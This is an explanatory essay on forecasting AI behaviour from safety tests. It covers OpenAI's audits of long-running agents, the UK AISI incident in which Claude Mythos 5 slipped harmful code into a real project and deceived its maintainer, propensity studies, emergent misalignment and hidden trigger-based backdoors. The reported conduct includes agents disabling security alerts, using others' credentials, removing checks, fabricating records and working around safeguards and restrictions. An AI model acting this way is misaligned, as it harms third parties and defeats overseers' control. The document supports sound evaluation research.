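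In its December statement, OpenAI says it can't put a model in every possible situation, so it combines three kinds of evidence. Fixed tests give every model the same tasks, which makes it easier to compare models and notice when a known problem gets worse. But a new model may recognise a test that the previous model did not. OpenAI accepts that its replays of agents' work have the same weakness, because inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses can reveal that the environment is artificial.

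Monitoring during training and internal use shows how models behave on a wider range of tasks. In one case, an agent was told not to send Slack messages, took this to include security notifications, and disabled them. Monitoring can still miss misbehaviour, and safeguards that block an action also prevent OpenAI from seeing what would have happened next. OpenAI's researchers may also do different work from its customers.

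OpenAI uses other AI agents as auditors to look for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. An auditor changes the task, watches how the model responds and adapts its next attempt. These audits have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Since an auditor keeps looking for conditions that produce a failure, its success rate doesn't estimate how often the failure will happen in real use.

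When an audit exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI confirms the finding and builds a new test to check whether later models have the same problem. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that developers who turn failures caught in deployment into tests, and keep improving models against them, may favour models that misbehave only when they correctly judge that nobody is monitoring them. Test scores would then improve while the remaining failures became harder to observe.

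## Long-running agents in situations the tests did not contain

A test can also miss a failure because it ends too soon. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone on one problem for very long periods. OpenAI first used the model internally, on a limited scale and under monitoring. It misbehaved in ways that the pre-release tests had not shown, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access.

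### How permitted steps can add up

OpenAI's existing tests suited models that worked for shorter periods. Those models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction. The next model often kept trying, although the earlier models' record suggested that it would stop too. In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The task's general instructions were to publish results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour getting past a restriction meant to prevent this and then published on GitHub, whereas earlier models gave up on publishing.

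Persistence alone can greatly increase a model's chance of getting past a restriction. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. A model that gives up after three attempts succeeds about 3% of the time, while an equally skilled model that makes 300 attempts succeeds about 95% of the time. A short test would show little difference between the two models.

Safeguards that check one action at a time also work less well on long runs. An employee who may spend up to £500 without approval can buy £9,000 of equipment in twenty orders of £450. Each order is within the rules, but the employer would have wanted to approve the total.

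OpenAI's model did something similar when it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. An automatic check blocked one attempt, and the model changed its approach so that the check no longer caught it. It wrote that it was getting around the check, both to the user and in its reasoning text. Anyone reading the whole run could probably have predicted where it was heading, which a filter checking single actions could not do.

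### Tests built from the incidents

OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into new tests. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. Forecasters need this kind of link between test results and behaviour in use, but OpenAI gives no figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how strong the link was.

OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it, and gave users more control over long sessions. It found that models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour aligned for longer. Any of these changes could have made production safer. To measure what the tests predict, a developer could compare several versions of a model under the same monitoring and check whether those with better test results also misbehave less in use.

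The memory problem affects any forecast based on short tests. The same request made after ten minutes of work and after ten hours belongs in different rows of the table of dispositions, because the model is responding to a different history.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one of the missed actions, the model issued a command to end every process it was allowed to end on the machine, but the command timed out. If OpenAI rated this action low-severity because the command failed, the rating is little guide to how much harm a similar action would do next time. By 20 July, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. An outsider can't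 use this to put an upper bound on the rate of circumvention without knowing the number of runs.

### Restarting a run from a fixed point

An incident leaves a record of only one run, which doesn't show how likely the model was to act that way. Researchers can learn more by restarting the run partway through, as they did after an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

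In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which is available only to selected organisations, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. After its first methods failed, it tried to get harmful code into a real software project unrelated to the test, and deceived the project's maintainer to get the code accepted. Internet access had widened the model's output channel, as access to the computer did for the models playing chess.

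The maintainer rejected the code, and according to Scientific American, AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI found actions outside the scope of the test in ten of 122 runs by seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among Mythos 5's 43. If both counts use the same definition, the other six models took such actions in one of their 79 runs.

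To restart a run, researchers keep everything up to a chosen point, including the instructions, the model's reasoning, its actions and their results. Call this history H. They discard the rest and let the model continue many times from H. The share of continuations that contain a behaviour B estimates P(B | H). The researchers then change one thing in the history, such as adding a sentence, and repeat the procedure with the altered history H′. The effect of the change is

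P(B | H′) − P(B | H).

With 100 continuations, an estimate of 83% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

Restarting a run can show that a reassuring outcome was luck. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of earlier incidents in which its models had reached real systems during tests. In one, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real. But when Anthropic restarted the run from various points, the model usually kept attacking.

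Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when the AISI incident was restarted from a point before the attack, Mythos 5 went on to attack in 83% of restarts. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's notes to warn that its actions could harm real people. In restarts from a point when the attack was already under way, the model stopped by itself only 2% of the time, and 5% of the time when Anthropic inserted explicit evidence that the model was dealing with real developers.

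Anthropic calls this "momentum" and says the model became convinced that its approach was sound by reading its own progress notes. This explanation is plausible because, by the middle of the attack, the model's input included its own statements that the maintainer was part of the simulation.

The 83% comes from restarts, so it measures only how often Mythos 5 attacks once a run has reached a similar point. The overall rate in new runs also depends on how many of them reach such a point. If a quarter did, and none of the others led to an attack, the overall rate would be 0.25 × 0.83, or about 21%.

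The same problem affects comparisons between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models attacked in 0% to 13% of restarts from the same point. But those models were continuing a history that Mythos 5 had written. On their own, they might rarely have reached that position, or might have reached it by a different route and been more committed to it.

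### What the model says and what it does

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's own experiments. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's earlier work with a summary, so that the text doesn't outgrow what the model can read. The researchers produced such a summary for the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the real internet.

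The researchers gave the model each edited summary, then either let it continue for up to 50 turns, with another system simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but even with all 16 it attacked in every continuation. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 continuations (12%). With so few continuations, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

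A forecaster who asked Mythos 5 about the harm and assumed it would act on its answer would have been wrong nearly every time. Stated beliefs predicted single decisions well in Smolin and Wilder's study, but here the model was many steps into a task it had failed to solve by the intended methods, and it often didn't consider whether anyone might be hurt.

Five of the six other models that AISI tested this way also attacked frequently in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

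An observer couldn't have reliably forecast an attack by reading the model's reasoning either. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who used such an assistant would have the same file, so it was no evidence either way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

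AISI's results seem to conflict with the fall from 83% to 13%. The difference is most likely due to timing, since Anthropic's warning came before the attack began and AISI's additions came when the model was about to submit the code. But the two groups also used different wording, so an experiment that put the same warning at several points in the run would give stronger evidence that timing was the cause.

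Hand-written edits may also understate the effect of real evidence. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared ways of changing a model's reasoning in scenarios about blackmail and whistleblowing. Sentences written by people had little effect, and the model often ignored or overrode them. Replacing a sentence with an alternative the model had generated changed its behaviour much more. But this can't fully explain AISI's result. Mythos 5 still attacked after the edits, even though they changed its answers to direct questions, so it had taken in the information.

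### Measuring what changes behaviour across many situations

Restarts explain one run in detail, while Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues looked for features that change behaviour across many situations in *Propensity Inference* (2026). They built 11 test environments, each with an opportunity for "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning that a model acts on its own in a way that violates norms or people's intentions. In one, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive should see, and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant.

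The researchers varied 12 features of these environments. Six are strategic, because they affect whether misbehaving would serve the AI's goals:

- whether it has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what people want
- whether it faces a threat such as replacement
- whether people will review its actions
- whether misbehaving would achieve anything
- whether its reasoning is private

The non-strategic features include instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently or to consult people, irrelevant filler text, and the date on which the scenario takes place. The researchers chose the value of each feature at random and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. They then fitted a logistic regression:

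P(unsanctioned action) = σ(b + c_1(F_1) + … + c_12(F_12)),

where σ is the usual S-shaped curve. The constant b sets the starting rate for a particular model in a particular environment, and c_i(F_i) is the effect of giving feature i the value F_i.

These effects multiply the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time, so the odds are 1 to 19. If one change doubles the odds and another triples them, they become 6 to 19, which is a rate of 24%. Measured in odds, a rise from 1% to 5% is much bigger than a rise from 50% to 54%.

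The regression is Bayesian. It starts from a prior that assumes very little about the size of each effect and updates it with the data to give a probability distribution for that size. The researchers report the mean of each distribution and the range that contains its middle 95%.

Strategic and non-strategic features predicted behaviour about equally well. A forecast based only on a model's incentives would therefore leave out features that matter about as much. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goals and people's, discouraging behaviour that people would disapprove of, and telling it whether to act independently. Strategic features didn't become more or less important overall in more capable models. There was some evidence that more capable models were more sensitive to goal conflict, but individual models varied a lot. The researchers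 acknowledge that deciding which features count as strategic is a judgement call.

Some researchers prefer to study how a model's behavior changes when conditions change, because a single rate often fits several explanations. If one model interferes with its own shutdown much less often than others, it may care less about continuing to exist, or it may be less inclined to interfere with any process that people have set up. These explanations lead to different predictions about how the model would respond to a threat that doesn't look like a shutdown procedure. To tell them apart, researchers can vary whether interfering would save the model.

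### The danger of starting from a failure

In the first versions of the 11 environments, the models almost never misbehaved, so the researchers modified the environments until the models did. This creates a risk of circular analysis. If someone adjusts a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the scenario was selected for its high rate and almost any change is likely to bring the rate closer to average. To reduce this problem, the researchers tested their modifications on randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

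Restarts of an incident carry the same risk, because researchers choose the run for having gone wrong. An irrelevant edit might also have reduced Mythos 5's 83%. The natural control is to add unrelated text of similar length. AISI's results are a partial substitute, since up to 16 additions to the summary didn't lower the attack rate, although they were made later in the run. It therefore seems unlikely that editing the notes was enough by itself to reduce the rate to 13%.

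### The task around a question

*Propensity Inference* examines features that its researchers expected to matter. Behaviour can also depend on seemingly incidental features, such as the kind of text a model is writing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make more than 1.2 million choices between two options. The models faced the same choices with no stated task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

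In one experiment, five models compared 15 countries on six traits, four of them subjective, such as which country has "better vibes", and two objective, such as life expectancy. Testing each model on each trait across ten pairs of contexts gave 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly in 111 of them (37%), compared with about 15 expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with 33 significant differences out of 60, and the small Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15. Context had a much larger effect than rewording the question or changing the temperature.

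In another experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, and the researchers used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. They also calculated exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome a model treats as equal to a fixed amount of another, such as lives in two regions. When the context changed, the broad ordering of categories of outcome stayed the same, but the exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. A model that treated ten lives in one region as equal to one life in another might, in a different context, put the number at about 25, or at four. Someone could therefore use a test to predict correctly which of two very different outcomes a model prefers, and still be badly wrong about the trade it would accept.

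A question without a task isn't a neutral baseline either. Compared with each model's average across contexts, all five models favoured the richer countries of the Global North more when they had no stated task, and the Global South more when writing a video script. Testing only the bare question would therefore have measured behaviour near one end of the range. But because all five models shifted in the same direction, testing four of them would have been enough to predict the direction for the fifth. The study covers written choices in a handful of genres, so it is weak evidence about how much context changes the actions of an agent with tools.

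### Forecasting when a feature is new

Suppose a forecaster knows how much each feature changes a model's behaviour and wants to predict its behaviour in a new environment that combines those features in a new way. The regression adds up the features' effects, but it also needs the starting rate b, which has not been measured in the new environment. If the starting rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, a feature that doubles the odds raises it to somewhere between 0.2% and 18%. The forecaster can therefore predict that the feature will make misbehaviour more common, but not how common it will be.

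Adding up the effects can also fail. In the Mythos 5 restarts, a warning before the attack lowered the rate from 83% to 13%, which is a fall of about 3.5 in the logarithm of the odds. Without further evidence, the model continued an attack already under way 98% of the time. If a warning had the same effect at that stage, the chance of continuing would be

σ(ln(0.98/0.02) − 3.5) ≈ σ(0.4) ≈ 60%,

so the model should stop in about 40% of restarts. Infobae's figure is 5%. The comparison is rough, because starting an attack and continuing one are different decisions and Anthropic presented the evidence differently. Still, an error this large suggests that the effect of a warning depends on how far the model has got. A regression can include an extra term for that, but only after someone has tested warnings at both stages. Twelve features form 66 pairs, and any of them might need such a term.

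If the feature is new, the regression has no estimate for it, and the forecaster has to decide which known feature it most resembles. That requires a theory of why the known features matter, and Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues call for testable theories of AI decision-making. Forecasters can partly check their method by withholding one environment or kind of feature from it and forecasting the results, as Smolin and Wilder did with framings and domains.

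Past results can still help a forecaster anticipate the kind of failure, even when they can't predict its rate. In its September analysis, Anthropic traced the earlier incidents to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards finishing the task, and it had already reported milder forms of both. The analysis also included a simulation of an earlier Mythos 5 incident. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 also had the highest rate in the restarts of the AISI run, so its rank among the models carried over better than the rates did.

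Anthropic got no warning from any of this before release. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic has since added an exercise with no permitted solution, and it expects that other gaps remain in its tests.

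## Predicting what further training will change

A forecast for one version of a model may not hold for the next, because developers keep training their models. A developer who trains a model to write better marketing copy intends to change only some of its dispositions. The training may change others too, and the old model's outputs don't show which ones. Replaying old conversations on the new model can reveal such changes, but predicting them before training is harder.

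### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws.

As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. When a user said she was fed up with her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions, so even a very large test before the training would have found no problem. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time after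 training.

Knowing that the training data contained insecure code would not have been enough to forecast the result either. When Betley and colleagues used the same code but had the user ask for security flaws, for example to teach with, the model didn't become broadly misaligned. They suggest that the model learns from the intentions the answers seem to reveal as well as from the code.

Other researchers have since found some regularities. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad answers from one of twelve combinations of topic (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising), then tested them on all twelve. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same topic. A developer who has trained a model on bad financial advice should therefore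 worry more about its medical advice than about its summaries of financial reports.

A forecast based on the data alone is incomplete, because the length of training also affects the result. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that misalignment appeared only after a model had nearly finished learning its task. Stopping earlier avoided it and kept an average of 93% of the task performance. Betley and colleagues are less optimistic about early stopping, because the model they tracked kept getting better at its task after misalignment had begun to appear.

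### Measuring many side effects at once

These studies began with a known surprise. To find out how predictable side effects are more generally, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, chose 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism and power-seeking, and tried to strengthen each one in four ways:

- a system prompt that tells the model to show the trait
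- eight examples of the trait placed in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples of the trait
- reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own replies for showing the trait

The experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (which hasn't been through the training that turns a model into an assistant) and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Only Qwen3.5-9B went through all four methods. After each run, the model answered at least 100 questions about every trait, and another model scored its replies from 0 to 100.

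For each model and method, the results form a matrix with a row for each induced trait and a column for each measured one. The 24 cells on the diagonal show whether the method strengthened the trait it was aimed at. The other 552 show spillover, the change in one trait when the researchers induce another. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

S(A → B) = z_B(model after inducing A) − z_B(original model),

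where z_B measures how strongly a model shows trait B:

z_B = (1/σ_B) · average of ln[(s + 0.5)/(100.5 − s)].

Here, s is the score of one reply, the average covers all the questions about B, and σ_B is the standard deviation of the logarithms. As with odds, changes near the ends of the scale count for more. In a typical run, the average size of the spillover was about a quarter of the effect on the intended trait.

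### Which forecasts worked

Hunter and colleagues scored each forecast by its rank correlation with the measured spillover. Rank correlation compares only the order of the cells in the two sets of numbers. The table shows the results for supervised fine-tuning.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| System prompts on the same model | 0.58 |
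| Average spillover from the other traits (drift) | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data aimed at no trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in humans | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B's predictions about itself | 0.23 |
| Spillover in the opposite direction, from B to A | 0.18 |

Other models gave the best forecasts, as they did for models without extra training. Two of the three models here are versions of the same one, which may have helped, but there is also evidence from a wider range of models. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to search for datasets with unexpected effects, then fine-tuned five other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on each of the 6,575 datasets found. For 72% of the datasets,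 the effect appeared in all five models. The figure fell to 53% for datasets whose effects three AI auditors had all failed to guess, so trying the data on another model first is less dependable when the effect is hard to foresee.

System prompts take much less compute, because they require no training. A developer can tell the current model to be cooperative and see what else changes. But this only works if the developer can say what the data will teach, and someone fine-tuning a model on code might not think to tell it to be malicious.

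Claude Opus 5.5 could read the questions and scoring rules, but not the results. Hunter and colleagues gave it various theories of how training generalises, and none clearly beat letting it use its own judgement. It made one set of forecasts for all the models, so it couldn't predict differences between them.

The forecast from human psychology assumes traits that go together in people will also go together in models. For example, honest and humble people tend to be less narcissistic. Its score rose from 0.32 to 0.41 for the pairs of traits most strongly correlated in humans.

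The models predicted how training would change them less accurately than Claude did. Qwen3.5-9B was asked to predict whether fine-tuning on one trait would raise, lower or not change another, and the other two models scored about the same as it did, at 0.24 and 0.25. This gives no sign that models have special knowledge of how training will change them, but it doesn't rule it out, because Claude is a far more capable forecaster. A fairer test would compare Qwen's predictions about itself with its predictions about Nemotron.

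### Training a model to cooperate

In Hunter and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on examples of cooperation made models less agreeable, less caring towards the user and more willing to help with harmful requests. On average, agreeableness and care for the user each fell by 0.52, and compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.84. Someone reasoning from human psychology would probably have predicted the opposite of all three changes.

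For example, suppose σ_B is 2 and a reply to a harmful request scored 5 for compliance before the training. The logarithm rises by 0.84 × 2 = 1.68, which gives a new score of about 23. The model would still mostly refuse, but less firmly.

Part of this change probably has little to do with cooperation. Hunter and colleagues use "drift" for the changes that occur in a model regardless of which trait they train. To forecast how training trait A will affect trait B, they average the effects on B of training each of the other traits. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 and lowered care for the user by 0.99. If the other models drifted by similar amounts, cooperation itself would account for only about 0.28 of the rise in compliance. Its own effect on care would be positive, at −0.52 + 0.99 = 0.47. The model would care less about users than before, but more than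 it would after most other training. The forecast from human psychology would then be right about cooperation's own effect on care but wrong about the overall change in the model.

Qwen3.5-9B mostly drifted towards its base version. Across the 24 traits, its drift had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the two versions. One explanation is that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of the training that made the model an assistant. Fine-tuning on data aimed at no particular trait also shifted the models, by about half as much as typical spillover.

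Another possible cause is imitation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the training examples, and a model may pick up other habits from its training text. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary answers written by three other models. Llama became clearly more like two of them, but its resemblance to the third was no better than chance.

Drift scored 0.58, the same as system prompts, without using any information about the trained trait. Much of the other methods' scores may therefore come from predicting which traits usually move. Subtracting drift from every cell before scoring would show how well each method predicts the effects of training a particular trait. There would still be something to predict, because some traits moved together even after the researchers removed the average spillover. Narcissism, power-seeking, risk-taking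 and sycophancy formed one such group in all three models.

### Why reinforcement learning gave a different pattern

Spillover from reinforcement learning had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with spillover from supervised fine-tuning. It was also much more symmetrical. If training trait B raised trait A, training A usually raised B too. Forecasts based on this symmetry scored 0.56 for reinforcement learning, compared with 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning.

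If training effects were symmetric, a developer could train a disposable copy of a model to be malicious and see which harmless traits rose with malice, since training those traits might also make a model malicious. With supervised fine-tuning, this check would miss a lot. For example, training models to be honest and humble lowered their narcissism by 0.59, but training them to be narcissistic barely changed their honesty and humility.

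Hunter and colleagues didn't test why the methods differ, but the way the methods work suggests a reason. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce another model's text, including its tone and opinions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and the reward depends only on the trait. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning of this kind favours solutions close to the original model, while supervised fine-tuning can move a model arbitrarily far from it. If reinforcement learning causes fewer incidental changes, a larger share of its spillover may come from real connections between traits, which could make the spillover more symmetrical.

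Training a model on its own replies can still make it misaligned. Askin and colleagues had a misaligned teacher model score a student model's replies to harmless prompts. The student became misaligned, more so than one trained to imitate the teacher's answers.

### How far the results go

Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so they can't separate the effect of a trait from chance variation in one training run. This could matter a great deal, because Ye and colleagues found that some of their datasets lost their effect when they repeated the training. Hunter and colleagues also left out the 24 of 240 runs that were meant to strengthen a trait but failed to. In supervised fine-tuning, most of these failures involved agreeableness, neuroticism, or care for users or animals, so the study provides less evidence about training those traits.

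A single AI judge produced all the scores. A second judge ranked a sample of 1,200 replies in nearly the same order, but people made only spot checks. The replies were at most 512 tokens long, and the models came from two families. Companies also train their models on far more than 50 examples, usually of many kinds.

### Forecasting from the data or the activations

Developers often don't know which trait a dataset will strengthen. According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on data about business skills, which turned out to make it more dishonest. To test whether experts can foresee such effects, Ye and colleagues showed machine learning researchers datasets of about 150 examples and asked which of eight behaviours each would cause. One dataset of everyday questions, for instance, made a model apologise repeatedly when criticised.

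The researchers were right in 63% of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 86%. Most of the datasets caused several of the behaviours, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Choosing "resisting shutdown" every time would have been right for about 67% of the datasets, which beats the researchers. When only the behaviour that each dataset was built to cause counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing, so the model had some real skill. Both might do better on ordinary training data, because these datasets came from a search for effects that are hard to predict.

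White-box access may help predict what further training will change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) examined the side effects of changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Across 67 behaviours and three open models, side effects were common and often asymmetric. The model's activations before the change predicted much more accurately than simple baselines whether another behaviour would rise or fall. However, steering leaves the weights alone, so the same method might not work for training, which changes them.

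## Models with hidden conditional behaviour

Training can also give a model a habit that appears only under a particular condition, and a test that doesn't include the condition won't reveal it. Suppose two models review research proposals. Both criticise weak proposals, but one gives only praise when the author mentions working at Anthropic. If no test proposal mentions Anthropic, nobody can distinguish the two models by their outputs. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built models with 14 habits, including this one, to measure how often an investigator can find them.

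### How many tests it takes to meet a trigger

Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger. If a tester draws m inputs at random, the chance that none contains the trigger is (1 − ε)^m. For a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once, the tester needs about 3/ε inputs (the rule of three). That is about 3,000 inputs if one input in 1,000 contains the trigger, and about 3 million if one in a million does.

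The tester also has to notice the behaviour when the trigger appears. If the model misbehaves on one in five triggered inputs, and the grader misses half of those cases, the tester needs ten times as many inputs as they would if every triggered input led to a detection.

Hidden conditional behaviour is often hard to detect because testers use the wrong inputs. Suppose the trigger appears in 0.1% of test inputs but 20% of real requests, perhaps because many of the model's users work at Anthropic and the testers didn't think of them. A tester who drew 14 real requests at random would have a 96% chance of seeing the trigger at least once.

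Some triggers are so specific that random sampling is very unlikely to find them. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a model to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a made-up code. Users wouldn't type that code by accident, so the behaviour would almost never appear in ordinary use. A trigger like this matters mainly when somebody knows the code and intends to use it.

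### Why the answers alone can't settle it

A model's answers to a fixed set of questions can make it seem more or less dangerous than it is. Suppose a developer uses such a set to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A look-up table that stores only good answers to these questions would seem dangerous, but it couldn't answer any others. Another model might recognise every question in the set and pass it to a component that gives ignorant answers. It would seem harmless, even if it could answer any other question on the subject.

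Neither model is realistic, but we dismiss them because of what we know about how developers build and train models, not because of the test answers. Two people who disagree about what training produces can therefore draw different conclusions from the same results.

A tester can rule out the look-up table by writing new questions after the developer has finished the model. To deal with the second model as well, the tester can draw the questions at random from real use and present them in a form the model can't distinguish from other requests. The model will then do in the test whatever it does in real use.

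### A lower bound on the error

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint from February, turns the argument into a theorem. Each reply has a loss between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst. The trigger appears in a share ε of test inputs and a share δ of real inputs, and L is the difference in average loss between inputs with and without the trigger. A tester sees the model's replies to m random test inputs and estimates its average loss in real use. However the tester does this, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

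(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m.

If m · ε is at most 1/6, then (1 − ε)^m is at least 5/6, and the bound becomes

5δL/24 ≈ 0.208 · δ · L.

For example, if the trigger appears in 20% of real inputs and always turns a harmless reply into the worst possible one, then δ = 0.2 and L = 1. The expected error is then at least 0.04, so a tester's estimate of the share of harmful replies would be off by at least four percentage points on average.

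The proof compares a safe model with one that is identical except that it misbehaves when the trigger appears. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, none of the test inputs contains the trigger. The two models then produce the same record, so the tester has to give both the same estimate, r. In the example, the safe model's true loss is 0 and the other's is 0.2, so the errors |r| and |r − 0.2| add up to at least 0.2 for any r. An estimate of 0.1 is wrong by 0.1 for both models, while an estimate of 0 is right for the safe model and wrong by 0.2 for the other.

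Whenever the records match, the two errors average at least δL/2, so the expected error is at least (δL/2) · (1 − ε)^m, or about 0.083 in the example. This bound is twice the one Srivastava published, because Srivastava's proof counts an error only when the estimate is on the wrong side of the midpoint, and then counts only half the distance between the true values.

The condition on m · ε restricts the result to small tests. With one trigger per 1,000 test inputs, the figure of 0.208 applies only up to 166 inputs. The general formula covers larger tests, but at the same trigger rate its bound falls to 0.018 at 1,000 inputs and 0.0025 at 3,000. The theorem is therefore about tests that are too small to be likely to include the trigger, and it does not rule out that larger black-box tests could succeed.

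Even this improvement depends partly on the set-up. In the proof, the tester knows that the model is one of two candidates, so they can tell from a single bad reply which one it is and how much harm it will do in use. A real tester who came across the trigger would still have to find out how often it appears in real requests.

Srivastava also proves that choosing each test based on earlier replies doesn't avoid the problem when the trigger could be anywhere. With such tests, though, the guaranteed error scales with how often the trigger appears in tests rather than in use.

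### What the bound assumes

The theorem requires the unsafe model to behave exactly like the safe one whenever the trigger is absent, but real models may reveal their hidden behaviour even then. Kutsyk and Zieliński asked one version of their French-speaking model general questions about its own behaviour, without the code. For 27% of the questions, at least one of the model's five answers described the habit. A tester who saw those answers would have had good reason to try prompts that might set it off.

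The bound also holds only for the worse of the two models. Srivastava acknowledges that it concerns worst cases and doesn't imply that trained models typically have hidden behaviour. Suppose a forecaster has good reason to think that only one model in 100 is unsafe. Calling every model safe then gives an average error of 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, far below 0.04. The forecaster will still be wrong by the full 0.2 about the unsafe model, and whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the behaviour is. The forecaster also needs evidence other than the test to estimate that one model in 100 is unsafe.

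The theorem does not require deception, or even a hidden mechanism. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested on data with little snow and then driven only in a snowy region. A tester who knew that snow was missing from the data could test the car in snow, but the theorem rules this out by assuming that all the inputs come at random from a fixed distribution.

A more extreme construction in the same paper does require deliberate design. The model receives two strings, x and π, and misbehaves when f(π) = x, where f is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Whoever runs the model has the key and can send a matching pair every time. A tester without the key could send random pairs for years without finding a match.

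This construction fails if the tester can compute f, because the tester can then pick any π, calculate the matching x and trigger the behaviour. White-box access would help if the tester could recover f from the weights. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a model by accident, so the result matters mainly to someone who distrusts the model's supplier.

### What the case for internal access requires

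Srivastava argues that white-box access avoids these limits. The method uses a probe that reads the model's activations and decides whether the trigger is present. If the probe correctly identifies a share α_1 of inputs with the trigger and a share α_0 of inputs without it, its quality is γ = α_0 + α_1 − 1. To estimate the average loss in real use to within t, with a chance of at most η of missing by more, it is enough to have

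m = (18/(γ²t²)) · ln(12/η)

inputs from real use, and the same number from the tests. With a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, an error of at most 0.05 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 62,000 of each.

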